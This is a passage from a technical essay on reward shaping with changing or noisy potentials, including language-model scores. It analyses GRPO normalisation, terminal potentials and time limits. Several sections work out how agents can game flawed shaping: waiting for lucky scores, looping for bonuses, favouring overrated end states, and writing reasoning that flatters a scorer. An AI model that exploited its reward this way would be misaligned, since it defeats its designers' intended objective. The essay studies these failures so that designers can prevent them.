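Here t′ is the time at which the agent arrives at the new state s′, and t is the time at which it arrived at the old state s. The result depends on this definition of t, because the shaping term then subtracts the potential that the old state had on arrival, even if the potential has changed since. So X_t = Y_t for every intermediate state, the leftover is zero, and the total is −Φ(s_0, t_0), given the usual condition on the final score.

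As with a fixed potential, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the potential the state received on arrival. That amount may differ on the next visit, but on any one visit it is the same for every action, so shaping doesn't change which action is best.

However, Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and a pre-filled table of action values no longer holds. Devlin and Kudenko showed that no starting table can reproduce a changing potential, because the table would have to contain changes that haven't happened yet.

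### Random potentials in a maze

They then tested the theorem with potentials that carried no useful information. An agent had to cross a maze, which took at least 41 steps. The reward was −1 for each step and 100 for reaching the goal, without discounting. The software reset an episode after 1,000 steps. Whenever the agent entered a state, the software drew a random potential between 0 and 50, added it to the reward and subtracted the potential it had drawn for the previous state.

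A second version, meant to mislead the agent, drew each potential between 0 and the agent's current distance from the goal, so states further away tended to score higher. A third agent had no shaping. All three used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of action values. At first they chose 40% of their actions at random, and this share fell to zero over the first 500 of 1,000 episodes. Devlin and Kudenko repeated the experiment 100 times.

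All three agents learned the 41-step route, although both shaped agents took longer. The uniform random potentials slowed learning more than the misleading ones did. The proposed explanation is that uniform random potentials contain no knowledge of the maze, whereas moving away from the goal is sometimes correct because the route winds. The experiment convincingly shows that an agent can still learn the best policy despite very large noise, since a single shaping term could be as large as 50 in either direction in a task where each step carried a penalty of 1.

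The result would have been much harder to get if each state's potential had been drawn again on departure. A potential drawn uniformly between 0 and 50 has a standard deviation of about 14.4. The best route has 40 intermediate states, so by the variance formula the leftover would have had a standard deviation of about 129, more than twice the route's return of about 60.

### Two agents, and a weaker guarantee

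The other experiment was a coordination game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 5, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and the reward is 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. With several agents, the theorem guarantees that the Nash equilibria stay the same. These are the combinations of policies where no agent gains by changing only its own. In this game, they are the safe branch and the two ways of matching.

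Each agent drew its own potentials, again between 0 and 50 in one version. In the misleading version, the state with a reward of −10 received a potential between 35 and 50, and every other state received one between 0 and 15. The discount factor was 0.99, and each of the 100 repeats ran for 500 episodes.

Without shaping, the agents learned to get the reward of 10 less than 10% of the time. With either kind of random shaping, they learned to get it more often and never settled on the outcome with a reward of −10. Random potentials could hardly have contained information about how to coordinate. Devlin and Kudenko attribute the improvement to changed exploration, which led the agents to a different equilibrium. So with several agents, shaping can change their final behavior even when every score cancels, because the theorem guarantees that the set of equilibria stays the same but not that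 the agents reach the same one.

### What the theorem covers

Scoring a state once per visit matches the procedure in these experiments, where a state gets a random number when the agent arrives and keeps it until the agent leaves. The number can come from a random number generator or a language model. The theorem does not cover scoring the state again on each call, because the software then subtracts a number that the state did not have when the agent arrived.

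The same distinction appears in a more general theory. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) defines potentials over an agent's whole history, not just its current state, and proves that shaping with such potentials can preserve optimal behaviour. If the software draws a score on arrival and keeps it, the score can be treated as part of that history, so the history determines the potential. If the software draws a new score on each call, it adds one number for a history and subtracts a different one for the same history, so that history has no single potential.

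The agents in the maze and the coordination game could not see the draws or react to a high score, because their tables listed only states and actions. The experiments therefore don't test an agent that can do so. With one score per visit, the algebra covers that agent too, because if the final score is always zero, every route has the same shaping total, −X_0, no matter what the agent knew along the way.

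### Is any changing potential safe?

Later papers often leave out part of the theorem. Müller and Kudenko write that policy invariance holds "even if the potential function dynamically changes over time", but omit the condition that the score used when the agent arrives at a state must match the score used when it leaves. Their own system, which uses a trained network as the potential, is safer than this suggests. It computes one new score per step, sets the final score to zero and retrains the network only between rounds of data collection.

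Other researchers are more cautious than they need to be. *Yahtzee* (2026) trained an agent on the dice game, using its network's forecast of part of the final score as the basis for a potential. It warns that this may violate the conditions for policy invariance, since the forecast changes during training. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict how much text a language model still has to generate, and suggests using the prediction as a potential. It recommends freezing the network first, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply to a network that is still training.

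Freezing the weights works for their network, which gives the same output for the same input. It would not be enough for a language model that samples its answers, because the model can still give the same state different scores.

Bahrpeyma states the theorem under three conditions. The potentials must be bounded, the final potential must not depend on the agent's last action, and the software must score the old state with the version in use when the agent leaves it and the new state with the version in use when the agent arrives. He assumes one version per step, so the agent leaves each state under the same version it arrived under. He concludes that "Dynamic shaping alone does not imply policy invariance", and gives a similar warning about stored moves when the software updates only one of the two scores.

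Even without randomness, software can easily give the same state two different scores. Suppose the potential is a network that trains after every step, and the program scores both states of each move with the newest version. The network scores a state at 0.500 when the agent enters it and, after an update, at 0.501 when the agent leaves, so the agent loses 0.001. If all the scores keep rising at that rate, a path with 100 intermediate states loses about 0.06, three times the reward lost to the detour in the locked room. Rising scores therefore penalize long routes, and falling scores reward them. Updating the network only between episodes avoids the problem, because the potential is then fixed within each episode.

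### When the score depends on the action

Matching the scores is still not enough if the potential depends on the action as well as the state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) reports this error in dynamic potential-based advice, a published method that turns an expert's advice into a potential for each state-action pair and keeps updating it during training. Its inventors claimed that policy invariance would hold if all the potentials started at zero.

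The scores cancel along a path except for −Φ_t(s, a), where Φ_t(s, a) is the current potential of the action the agent is about to take. This term differs between actions, so it can change how they rank. Starting the potentials at zero helps only with the first action, because they change after that.

In the locked room, when the agent has the key, opening the door is worth 0.99 and dropping the key is worth 0.9703. Suppose a language model scores the actions themselves, giving 0.6 to opening the door and 0.5 to dropping the key. Shaping subtracts each action's score from its value, leaving 0.39 for opening the door and 0.4703 for dropping the key. Dropping the key now looks better, even though the model ranked the actions correctly, because shaping subtracts more from the action with the higher score.

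Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal and an expert who rewarded moves away from it. Over 50 runs, agents using the published method failed to learn the shortest route, and more exploration didn't help. When the researchers added Φ_t(s, a) back before comparing actions, the agents learned the route. But the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent without shaping, even when the expert gave good advice. The potentials kept changing, so the amount the agent added back no longer matched the amount that had gone into its earlier rewards.

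## When fresh scores still preserve the best policy on average

With a fresh score per call, the leftover in a single episode can be many times larger than the return lost by taking a detour. But if the arrival and departure scores for each state have the same average, the leftover averages zero over many episodes. An agent that maximises its expected return then has the same best policies as without shaping.

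### The claim and its proof

Suppose that the scores are bounded, the final score is zero, and every call that scores a state s has an average of Φ̄(s), whatever happened before the call. The agent's choice of action counts as something that happened before, because the software asks for the departure score only after the agent has committed to a move. Then, for every policy,

expected return with shaping = expected return without shaping − Φ̄(s_0)

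To prove this, take a move from s to s′. It adds γY − X to the reward, where Y is the arrival score of s′ and X is the departure score of s. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages (this is called linearity of expectation), so on average the move adds

γΦ̄(s′) − Φ̄(s)

This is the shaping term of the fixed potential Φ̄. Such terms telescope, so their expected total over an episode is −Φ̄(s_0). This shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policies don't change.

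In one episode in the locked room, chance variation in the scores gave the detour a return of 1.0527. Over many episodes with the same mean potentials, the detour averages 0.7606 and the direct route 0.7801, the same as with a fixed potential.

The proof uses only averages, so the errors can be large, lopsided, or worse in some states than in others. The two scores for one move can even be correlated, for instance because both come from a single prompt, as long as the old state's average score doesn't depend on where the agent went next.

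### A fair game

An agent can't gain more reward by remembering its past scores. Suppose it picks up the key and gets an arrival score of 0.6, when the mean potential is 0.5. It is now 0.1 ahead. When it leaves, a new score, averaging 0.5, is subtracted whichever action it takes. The 0.1 lead therefore doesn't affect which action is best, and the agent should still open the door.

Each arrival error adds to the agent's return and each departure error subtracts from it, both scaled by the discount factor. Whatever the agent has seen so far, the next error averages zero, so the running total is a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game. The agent can seek out noisy states, avoid them or finish early, but the expected total stays at zero. A gambler might try doubling the stakes until a win comes, but the agent can't do this because the scores are bounded and discounting only shrinks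 the errors. The final score must still be zero, since an agent that could keep it might have a reason to end the episode early.

The scores must have the right averages "whatever happened before the call" because a learning agent changes its policy in response to the scores it has received, including those from earlier episodes. Even an agent that never sees a score directly responds to it, because the score affects its rewards. The averages must therefore be right given everything the agent could have learned from. If the policy were fixed in advance, it would be enough for the averages to be right over all episodes.

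### Every policy, but not every trajectory

A fixed potential gives a stronger result, because the shaping total is −Φ(s_0) on every trajectory. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the guarantee to agents that see only a small area around themselves. The extension still works with fresh scores because, although the total is correct only on average, this holds for every policy.

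Time limits cause a small error in both cases if the software cuts an episode off without setting the final score to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's episodes last at most 324 steps, so with mean potentials between 0 and 1, the cut-off can change the difference between two policies' expected returns by at most about 0.99³²⁴, or 0.04.

The distinction between averages and single trajectories also appears in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which identifies the changes to a reward that leave various quantities derived from it unchanged. Action values stay the same if the reward is redistributed among the possible next states, provided its average for each state and action doesn't change. Apart from changes to transitions that can never happen, however, only potential-based shaping with a potential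 of zero at the start preserves the returns of individual trajectories.

Skalse and colleagues study deterministic rewards, but their result on action values covers scoring noise if we count the two scores as part of the next state. They also show that a redistribution that averages out in one environment can become almost any reward in another where the next states have different probabilities. Scoring noise doesn't have this weakness, because its errors average out over model calls for each move, regardless of how likely the move is.

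### Why Q-learning tolerates the noise

After a move, Q-learning takes the table entry for the agent's action and shifts it a fraction α of the way towards a target:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [R + γY − X + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The scores enter the target by addition, so their errors average out over many visits. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) states the corresponding theorem for noisy rewards whose average is correct. In a task with finitely many states and actions, Q-learning converges to the optimal values with probability 1 if the learning rates α sum to infinity and their squares have a finite sum.

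Setting α to 1/n on the nth visit satisfies both conditions. The infinite sum lets the agent recover from any starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of the noise shrink to zero. With a constant α, the last few draws always carry some weight, so the values keep fluctuating. The noise increases the number of visits the agent needs. The theorem does not cover neural networks.

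Wang and colleagues focused mainly on rewards whose errors do not average to zero, as when a sensor often reports a high reward as a low one. More data does not help with such errors, because Q-learning converges to the values of the wrong reward. The correction they proposed requires the error rates, which must be known or estimated.

### When the averages are wrong

Small violations of the conditions can change the best policy. In the locked room, the detour lowers the return by only 0.0195. Suppose that the arrival prompt's wording makes it score every state 0.06 higher on average than the departure prompt. Each visit then adds 0.06 before discounting. The detour visits two more states than the direct route, which adds 0.06 × (0.9703 + 0.9606) = 0.116 to its return and makes it the better choice. A gap of just over 0.01 would be enough to do this. With a gap of 0.06, an agent that wanders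 forever collects about 5.9, far more than the goal is worth.

The agent must also be unable to refuse a charge after seeing it. Suppose that only the key state's score varies, and that its departure score is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. The software shows this score to the agent before it moves. The agent can also wait, in which case the software skips the shaping term because nothing has changed, and then draws a new score. Opening the door is worth 0.99 before shaping, so opening it immediately gives 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 on average. If V is the value of waiting until the charge is 0.4, then

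V = 0.5 × (0.99 − 0.4) + 0.5 × 0.99 × V

which gives V = 0.584. The agent now prefers to stand still half the time. Showing the score would do no harm if the charge also applied to waiting, because it would then lower the value of every action equally.

Errors that persist from one call to the next are harder to spot. Suppose the software stores the model's answers to the arrival and departure prompts separately, and the stored scores for the key state are 0.6 and 0.5. Both prompts average 0.5, so nobody could have predicted the gap, but every visit now adds 0.1 to the agent's reward. A second visit on the detour adds 0.097, which is more than the agent loses by taking the detour, and the agent can learn this from experience. If the gap had gone the other way, the agent would have taken the direct route, so the effects of good and bad luck don't balance.

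Clipping can also make two equal average scores differ. If a state's scores average 0.95 with normally distributed errors of σ = 0.1, clipping them to the range from 0 to 1 lowers the average to 0.930. When the arrival and departure calls are equally noisy, both have this lower average, which becomes the state's mean potential. If the arrival call is noise-free and the departure call is not, perhaps because they run at different temperatures, the agent gains an average of 0.02 per visit.

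When the model returns a malformed answer, repeating the call until it gives a number is safe if the software does this for both scores and the readable answers have the same average. Dropping the whole shaping term can be unsafe. Suppose the software asks about each move in a single prompt, and when the agent drops the key, the model has a one-in-five chance of explaining the mistake instead of giving numbers. If the software then skips the shaping term, the agent avoids a fifth of the 0.302 penalty on average. After discounting, this adds 0.060 to its return, three times what the detour takes away.

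### Training algorithms that do more than average

Even if every score has the right average, the training algorithm may process the rewards in a way that doesn't preserve that average. Unlike the average of a sum, the average of a maximum, a ratio or a clipped value generally can't be calculated from the averages of the inputs alone.

Replacing negative changes in score with zero, for example, brings back the bicycle problem. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that this change rewards the agent for going round any loop on which the potential varies. In their grid, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares could earn a discounted total of about 2.0, while the goal is worth at most 1. They trained 20 agents with this bonus, and none learned the task.

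Their potential had no noise, so an agent had to move to collect the bonus. With fresh scores, an agent can collect it while standing still. The difference between two independent scores of the same state averages zero, but its positive part averages 0.056 when the errors are normal with σ = 0.1. An agent that never moves would earn about 5.6 over an endless run.

Q-learning has a milder form of the problem, because its target contains a maximum over estimated action values. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the larger estimate is too high by 0.056 on average. States with noisy estimates can therefore be overvalued for a while. The errors in the estimates shrink as α does, so this is consistent with the convergence theorem.

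#### Dividing by a group's standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, runs several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of what the model did in that attempt.

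Subtracting the group's average reward is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation is not. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two attempts, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards, so the algorithm learns which attempt scored higher but not by how much.

This can reverse a preference even when all the averages are right. In the locked room, only the detour returns to the start state. Suppose the model gives that state an arrival score of 0.25 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2. The state's departure score is always 0.2, and all other scores are fixed. The detour's return is then 0.8096 four times out of five and 0.5646 otherwise. Its average return is still 0.7606, below the direct route's 0.7801, but the detour has the higher return in four out of five comparisons. GRPO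 with groups of two would therefore train the agent to drop the key.

The example works only if the arrival and departure scores have different distributions. If they were independent draws from the same distribution, their difference would be symmetric around zero, and the detour would win at most half the comparisons. Using the same prompt and settings for both calls therefore gives some protection that equal averages alone do not.

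Bereket and Leskovec (2025) measured the damage from this division in a different task with random outcomes in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event, using a reward whose average is highest when the predicted probability is correct. In a simulation, GRPO pushed the predictions to the lowest or highest probability available. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, the gap was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

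The group's standard deviation depends on which outcome occurred, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others. Without the division, the expected advantages are correct up to a constant factor. PPO also produced accurate probabilities. Its clipping limits how far an update can move the policy but doesn't alter the reward.

Dividing also inflates differences that are entirely noise. Suppose all four attempts in a group fail. With a fixed potential and a final score of zero, they have the same return, and *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that a group with identical rewards produces no update. With fresh scores, the returns differ slightly by chance, and the division scales these differences up to the size of a real success or failure. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum error in the update grows as the variance of a prompt's rewards shrinks. In *Jointly Reinforcing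 Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and noise-free.

Some implementations break the cancellation even without noise. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes language-model agents trained on changes in a potential, using a version of GRPO that treats every step as a separate sample. Each step's advantage depends on its own reward compared with those of up to 200 other steps, so a step that raises the potential gets full credit, and the later shaping term that offsets the gain counts against a different step. The total shaping reward stayed bounded, but the advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9. The shaped agents collapsed into behaviour that maximised the shaping reward, while none of the baselines did. The paper attributes the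 collapse mainly to the shaping, because the baselines had the same penalties and normalisation.

#### Keeping the best episodes

Some training methods generate several episodes, keep the one with the highest return and train the agent to imitate it. If that return includes fresh scores, the selection favours routes with noisier returns. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the shaped return is 0.221 for the direct route and 0.293 for the detour, which has two more states to score. Assuming normal errors, the best of ten direct episodes averages 1.12 and the best of ten detours averages 1.21. The agent would imitate the detour even though it is worse on average. Selecting episodes by the task reward alone avoids this.

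### Potentials that are averages by design

If the software could compute an average score instead of sampling one, the terms would cancel on every trajectory and none of these selection effects would arise. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for agents with unreliable sensors. It tracks progress with a reward machine, a diagram of the stages of a task, such as fetching coffee and then delivering it to an office.

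The agent can't be sure which stage it has reached. In one example, a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time reports coffee, but only 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine, so the probability that the agent has found one is just 0.65. The software therefore keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each stage, and defines the potential as

Φ(belief) = sum over stages of (probability of the stage × potential of the stage)

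The software computes this number once for each belief and uses it on both arrival and departure, so the two scores match even if a sensor error makes the potential misleading. If the software instead picked a stage at random from the belief for each call, the average would be the same, but the terms would cancel only on average.

Parac and colleagues work through a case with γ = 0.9. The agent starts out certain that it is in a stage with potential 3, then becomes equally unsure between stages with potentials 3 and 4. The shaping term is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15. But the stage with potential 4 is the completed task, whose final potential should be zero. If the software leaves it at 4, an agent that finishes after T moves retains 4γ^T from shaping. This mostly rewards finishing quickly, as the task already does, but policy invariance no longer holds.

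The potential of failure is also a problem, because it is minus infinity in theory and a large negative number in practice. If that number were −10,000, a believed failure probability of 0.0001 would lower the potential by 1.

A belief summarizes the agent's history, and both *BAMDP Shaping* and *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allow potentials that depend on history. Bahrpeyma classifies a fixed potential over beliefs as ordinary static shaping on an enlarged state, even though the belief changes at every step. Parac and colleagues' method also relearns the reward machine during training, but decides whether to do so only when an episode ends.

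A language model can supply a similar average if the software can read the probability it assigns to each possible score. Weighting the scores by those probabilities, as TrustJudge does, gives the mean for that prompt without sampling. This works when the model answers with a number straight away. If it writes out its reasoning first, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it produced in that call, so the result again varies from call to call.

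## Profiting from a lucky score by ending the episode

As Müller and Kudenko explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it on the next move, but the last state of an episode has no next move. The agent therefore keeps the last state's potential unless the software sets it to zero.

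### Why the final score must be zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The agent chooses between them from a state with a potential of 0. Without shaping, it should choose the end state with the reward of 100. With shaping, the two moves are worth 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Discount factors in practice are nearly always much higher.

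The shaping terms cancel correctly here, leaving γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The first term is a problem because the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends.

Two earlier conditions didn't solve this. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 condition dealt with the shaping reward for moves out of a goal state, but the agent makes no such moves, and the problem comes from the score it receives on entering the goal. In his 2010 thesis, Grześ proposed setting the whole shaping term of the last move to zero. That removes the goal's score, but it also stops the potential of the state before the goal from being subtracted. In the locked room, the agent would keep the 0.8 for the open door, and its shaping total would be 0.5841 instead of −0.2. A designer could then recreate the two-goal problem by giving the high potentials to the states just before the goals. Setting only the potential of the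 last state to zero avoids both problems.

The potential is set to zero only at the end of a trajectory, so a state that ends one episode can keep its ordinary score in another episode that passes through it. Grześ also shows that without discounting, giving every end state the same constant potential is harmless if the agent always reaches one. With discounting, a constant C contributes γ^T C, which rewards finishing early if C is positive and finishing late if C is negative.

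Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, state a more general condition. At each step, the expected value of the discounted final potential minus the current potential must not depend on the agent's next action. Some non-zero final potentials satisfy this. Their method turns an exploration bonus into a potential and, at the last step, subtracts everything the bonus has added, which brings the total to zero. A language model's score for the last state has no such relationship to the earlier scores.

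With several agents, a non-zero final score can create a new equilibrium. Grześ uses the coordination game from Devlin and Kudenko's experiments and gives a large potential to the outcome with a reward of −10. If the game ends there, both agents do best by failing to coordinate. Devlin and Kudenko's misleading potentials also favoured that outcome, but their agents never settled on it. This suggests that their software did subtract the score at the end of the episode.

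Setting the final score to zero has side effects during learning. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the last move gets a penalty of up to 1, which could cancel a goal reward of 1. Müller and Kudenko therefore keep the potential below 0.9 in their system based on a vision-language model, so that the net reward for reaching the goal is always positive. If scores are negative, such as minus the distance to the goal, the last move gets a bonus wherever the episode ends. In the grid used by Khabibullaev and Dandekar, an agent halfway to the goal gets a shaping reward of 0.5 for stepping into lava, which kills it, and at most 0.12 for a step forward. The best policy doesn't change, but a learner may need many episodes to find it.

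### A game of waiting and stopping

Noise gives the agent another way to profit from a final score, even when all the end states have the same mean potential. Suppose an agent enters a state and receives an arrival score of 0 or 1, with equal probability. After seeing the score, it can stop, which ends the episode, or wait. Waiting counts as leaving the state and arriving again, and the episode ends after the second arrival. There is no task reward, γ is 1, and the charge for the start state is left out because it is the same for every plan.

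First suppose that the software uses one score per visit and lets the agent keep the final score. If the agent waits, it pays back exactly what it received and gets a new score, so its total is whatever score it ends on. A plan that ignores the scores averages 0.5. The agent can do better by stopping on a 1 and waiting on a 0, which averages

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75

The gain is 0.25. The agent can discard a poor draw without loss, because a state that added 0 to its reward on arrival also subtracts 0 on departure.

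When each call draws a fresh score, waiting no longer improves the expected total after a poor draw. If an agent receives 0 and waits, a new departure score is subtracted and a new arrival score is added. Both average 0.5, so its expected total is still 0. Stopping on a 1 and waiting on a 0 therefore averages ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, the same as every other plan, which is consistent with the fair-game argument.

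With one score per state, waiting brings back the same number, so there is nothing to gain from it.

If the final score must be zero, the software treats stopping as a move to an end state with a potential of 0 and subtracts the departure score from the agent's reward. If each visit is scored only once, the agent's shaping rewards then add up to 0 whatever it does.

| Scoring rule | Final score kept, agent ignores the score | Final score kept, agent stops on 1 and waits on 0 | Final score zero, either plan |
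|---|---|---|---|
| One score per state | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One score per visit | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Fresh score per call | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 on average |

Storing each score on arrival and reusing it on departure removes the leftover noise, so the shaping terms cancel again. However, it also lets the agent discard poor scores without penalty. If the software lets the agent keep the final score, the agent can profit by ending the episode on a lucky one, an exploit that did not exist with fresh scores. A designer who stores scores should also set the final score to zero.

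How the software sets the terminal potential to zero also matters. Suppose it subtracts the exact arrival score when the agent stops, but a fresh score when the agent makes any other move. An agent that received 0 should then stop, because it loses nothing by stopping and 0.5 on average by waiting. An agent that received 1 should wait, because it loses 0.5 on average instead of 1. This plan also gains 0.25. The software has to use the same rule for stopping as for any other move when it chooses which score to subtract.

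The gain is smaller with realistic noise, but it can still change what the agent does. Suppose the final score has a mean of 0.5 and normal errors with σ = 0.1, finishing earns a reward of 1, and the agent can wait any number of times. With γ = 0.99 and one score per visit, the agent does best by waiting for a score above about 0.56. Roughly one score in four is that high, so the agent waits about three times on average before finishing a task it could have finished immediately.

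The agent can do this only if it knows the score before it chooses. It could get the score as part of its input, remember its last reward, or read the score in a log that the software adds to its prompt. In terms of Forbes and colleagues' condition, once the agent has received a 1, the final potential minus the current potential is 0 if it stops and −0.5 on average if it waits. An agent that sees only the state can't act on that difference, so it averages 0.5 in the two-arrival game however it plays.

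### End states with inflated scores

With one score per state, the agent only needs to recognise the end states and learn from experience which ones give the most reward. It doesn't need to see any scores.

Suppose ten end states are equally good, and the language model scores each one once, with independent normal errors of standard deviation σ. The highest of the ten scores is too high by 1.54σ on average, or 0.154 with σ = 0.1. Every episode that ends in that state receives the same inflated score, so an agent that keeps the final score learns to go there. More training strengthens this preference, because the state is never rescored and the error can't average out.

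The agent will also accept a worse route to reach an overrated end state. If the mean potential is 0.5 and reaching any end state earns 1, a typical end state is worth 1.5 on arrival and the overrated one is worth 1.654. With γ = 0.99, the agent would take up to nine extra steps to reach the overrated one.

The problem grows slowly with the number of end states. The average error of the highest score is 2.51σ for 100 states and 3.24σ for 1,000. If an episode ends with a written answer, each possible answer is a separate end state, so there can be far more than 1,000. Setting the final score to zero also removes this incentive, because the inflated score is then subtracted back out.

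### Time limits

Software often ends an episode because time has run out, even though the task could have continued. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments, calls this truncation and distinguishes it from termination, where the task has ended. After termination, the agent can earn no more reward, so the value of the last state is 0. After truncation, the learning algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the agent would still have earned.

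Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the right way to treat a time limit depends on the task. If the limit is part of the task, reaching it is a real ending, and the agent must be able to observe how much time is left. In one of their examples, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, which an agent can't learn if it can't observe the time left.

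If the limit exists only to make training more varied, Pardo and colleagues recommend adding the value estimate. In one test, they trained a simulated one-legged robot this way in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

The two treatments need different final scores. When the cut counts as an ending, the final score must be zero, as Grześ says for episodes that stop after a fixed number of steps. A nonzero final score does little harm if the limit is as long as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's, but at a limit of 20 steps, 82% of it would remain after discounting.

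When the algorithm adds a value estimate, the last state should keep its ordinary score. Write V(s_T) for the value of the last state without shaping. An agent trained on shaped rewards learns V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), because it expects to pay the departure score later. The last arrival score and the value estimate then add up to

γΦ(s_T) + γ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = γV(s_T)

The estimate already subtracts the final state's potential, which the agent would have lost on its next move. If the software also sets that potential to zero in the last move's shaping term, the agent never receives the amount that the estimate subtracts. With Φ(s_T) = 0.8, the learning target for the last move would be 0.79 too low. Müller and Kudenko (2025) recommend a zero potential at truncation too, which is right only if the algorithm treats truncation as the end of the episode.

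#### When the cut depends on the score

With noisy scores, the agent receives the arrival score Y_T, but a value estimate based only on the state subtracts the mean potential. With one score per visit, the part that remains is

γ^T (Y_T − Φ̄(s_T))

The error in the final score averages zero if the software always cuts the episode at a preset time, but not if the cut depends on the score. Suppose that, to save time, the software ends an episode as soon as a score exceeds 0.6, and the agent is waiting in a state with a mean potential of 0.5. With σ = 0.1, the scores that trigger the cut are too high by 0.153 on average. If the cut comes after 20 moves, the agent gains an average of 0.125 after discounting, and it can seek out such gains by waiting in states whose scores vary a lot.

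With a fresh score per call, ending the episode in the same way gives no expected gain. The last arrival score is still too high on average, but the agent also received low scores on its earlier arrivals and lost the full average score each time it left. These losses offset the gain, as in the two-arrival game.

When each visit gets one score, one remedy is to include the stored score in the inputs to the value estimate. The estimate can then subtract Y_T instead of Φ̄(s_T), which leaves no leftover term. Bahrpeyma argues more generally that when a potential depends on extra information, policy invariance holds only for a state or history that contains that information. The other remedy is to choose when to end the episode without looking at the scores.

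### A reward that consists of the final score

Several recent papers on language models, including *Length Value Model* by Zhang and colleagues, state that the final score must be zero. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also requires the shaping to use the same discount factor as the return. *TACO* (2026) scores a state by whether the model can answer correctly from there. It proves invariance with a zero final score but calls the proof a soundness argument, not a guarantee for the whole system, partly because its training method, GRPO, normalises rewards within each group.

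A paper from February 2026 leaves the condition out. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a model to score the quality of written reasoning, then used the scores to train other language models to solve problems. The reward for an answer is

reward = correct × (0.8 + 0.2 × reasoning score)

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and the reasoning score lies between 0 and 1. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing, and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. They claim that this reward has the same set of optimal policies as a reward for correctness alone.

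Their argument treats the reasoning score as a potential. They give the bare question a score of 0 and add up the shaping terms over the answer. Everything cancels except γ^T Φ(s_T), the discounted score of the finished answer. They present this as convenient because the software never has to score unfinished reasoning. But policy invariance requires the remaining term to be zero. Since the question's score is also 0, the total shaping reward would then be zero, and the bonus would disappear.

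The claim is false, as a comparison of two policies shows. Both always answer correctly, but one has an average reasoning score of 0.9 and the other 0.5. Under the reward for correctness, both earn 1 and are optimal. Under the combined reward, they earn 0.98 and 0.90, so the second is no longer optimal.

If the model being trained can answer every question correctly, the best policy under the combined reward always gives the correct answer with the highest reasoning score, so it is also optimal for correctness alone. Real models make mistakes, however, and the combined reward can rank a less accurate model higher. A model that is right 95% of the time with an average reasoning score of 0.2 on its correct answers earns 0.798, while one that is right 90% of the time with an average of 0.9 earns 0.882. True potential-based shaping would rank the more accurate model higher.

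The proof in the appendix repeats the standard Bellman argument, which requires a potential that depends only on the current state and is zero at the end of the episode. The potential in this paper also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which is usually not yet determined halfway through the reasoning.

The error affects the guarantee but not the measured results. Models trained with the combined reward generally did better than models trained on correctness alone across ten benchmarks in science, mathematics and general reasoning, with average gains of up to 3.9 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues wanted training to favour some correct answers over others, and their reward does this. However, it does so as an ordinary bonus for good reasoning, so its safety depends on the accuracy of the scores.

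Their scorer is a trained network that outputs a number directly, so the same reasoning should get the same score each time. The agent can't profit by waiting for a lucky draw, but it can learn to produce reasoning that the scorer overrates, including flattering wording at the end. The scorer agreed with the preferred choice on 88.6% of validation pairs, so such errors are possible. Reasoning scores rose steadily during training, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also preferred the trained models' reasoning in direct comparisons. Those comparisons are only partly independent evidence of better reasoning, because DeepSeek-V3.2 also labelled the scorer's training pairs, and the scorer may have learned its mistakes.

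## When the agent influences the text that is scored

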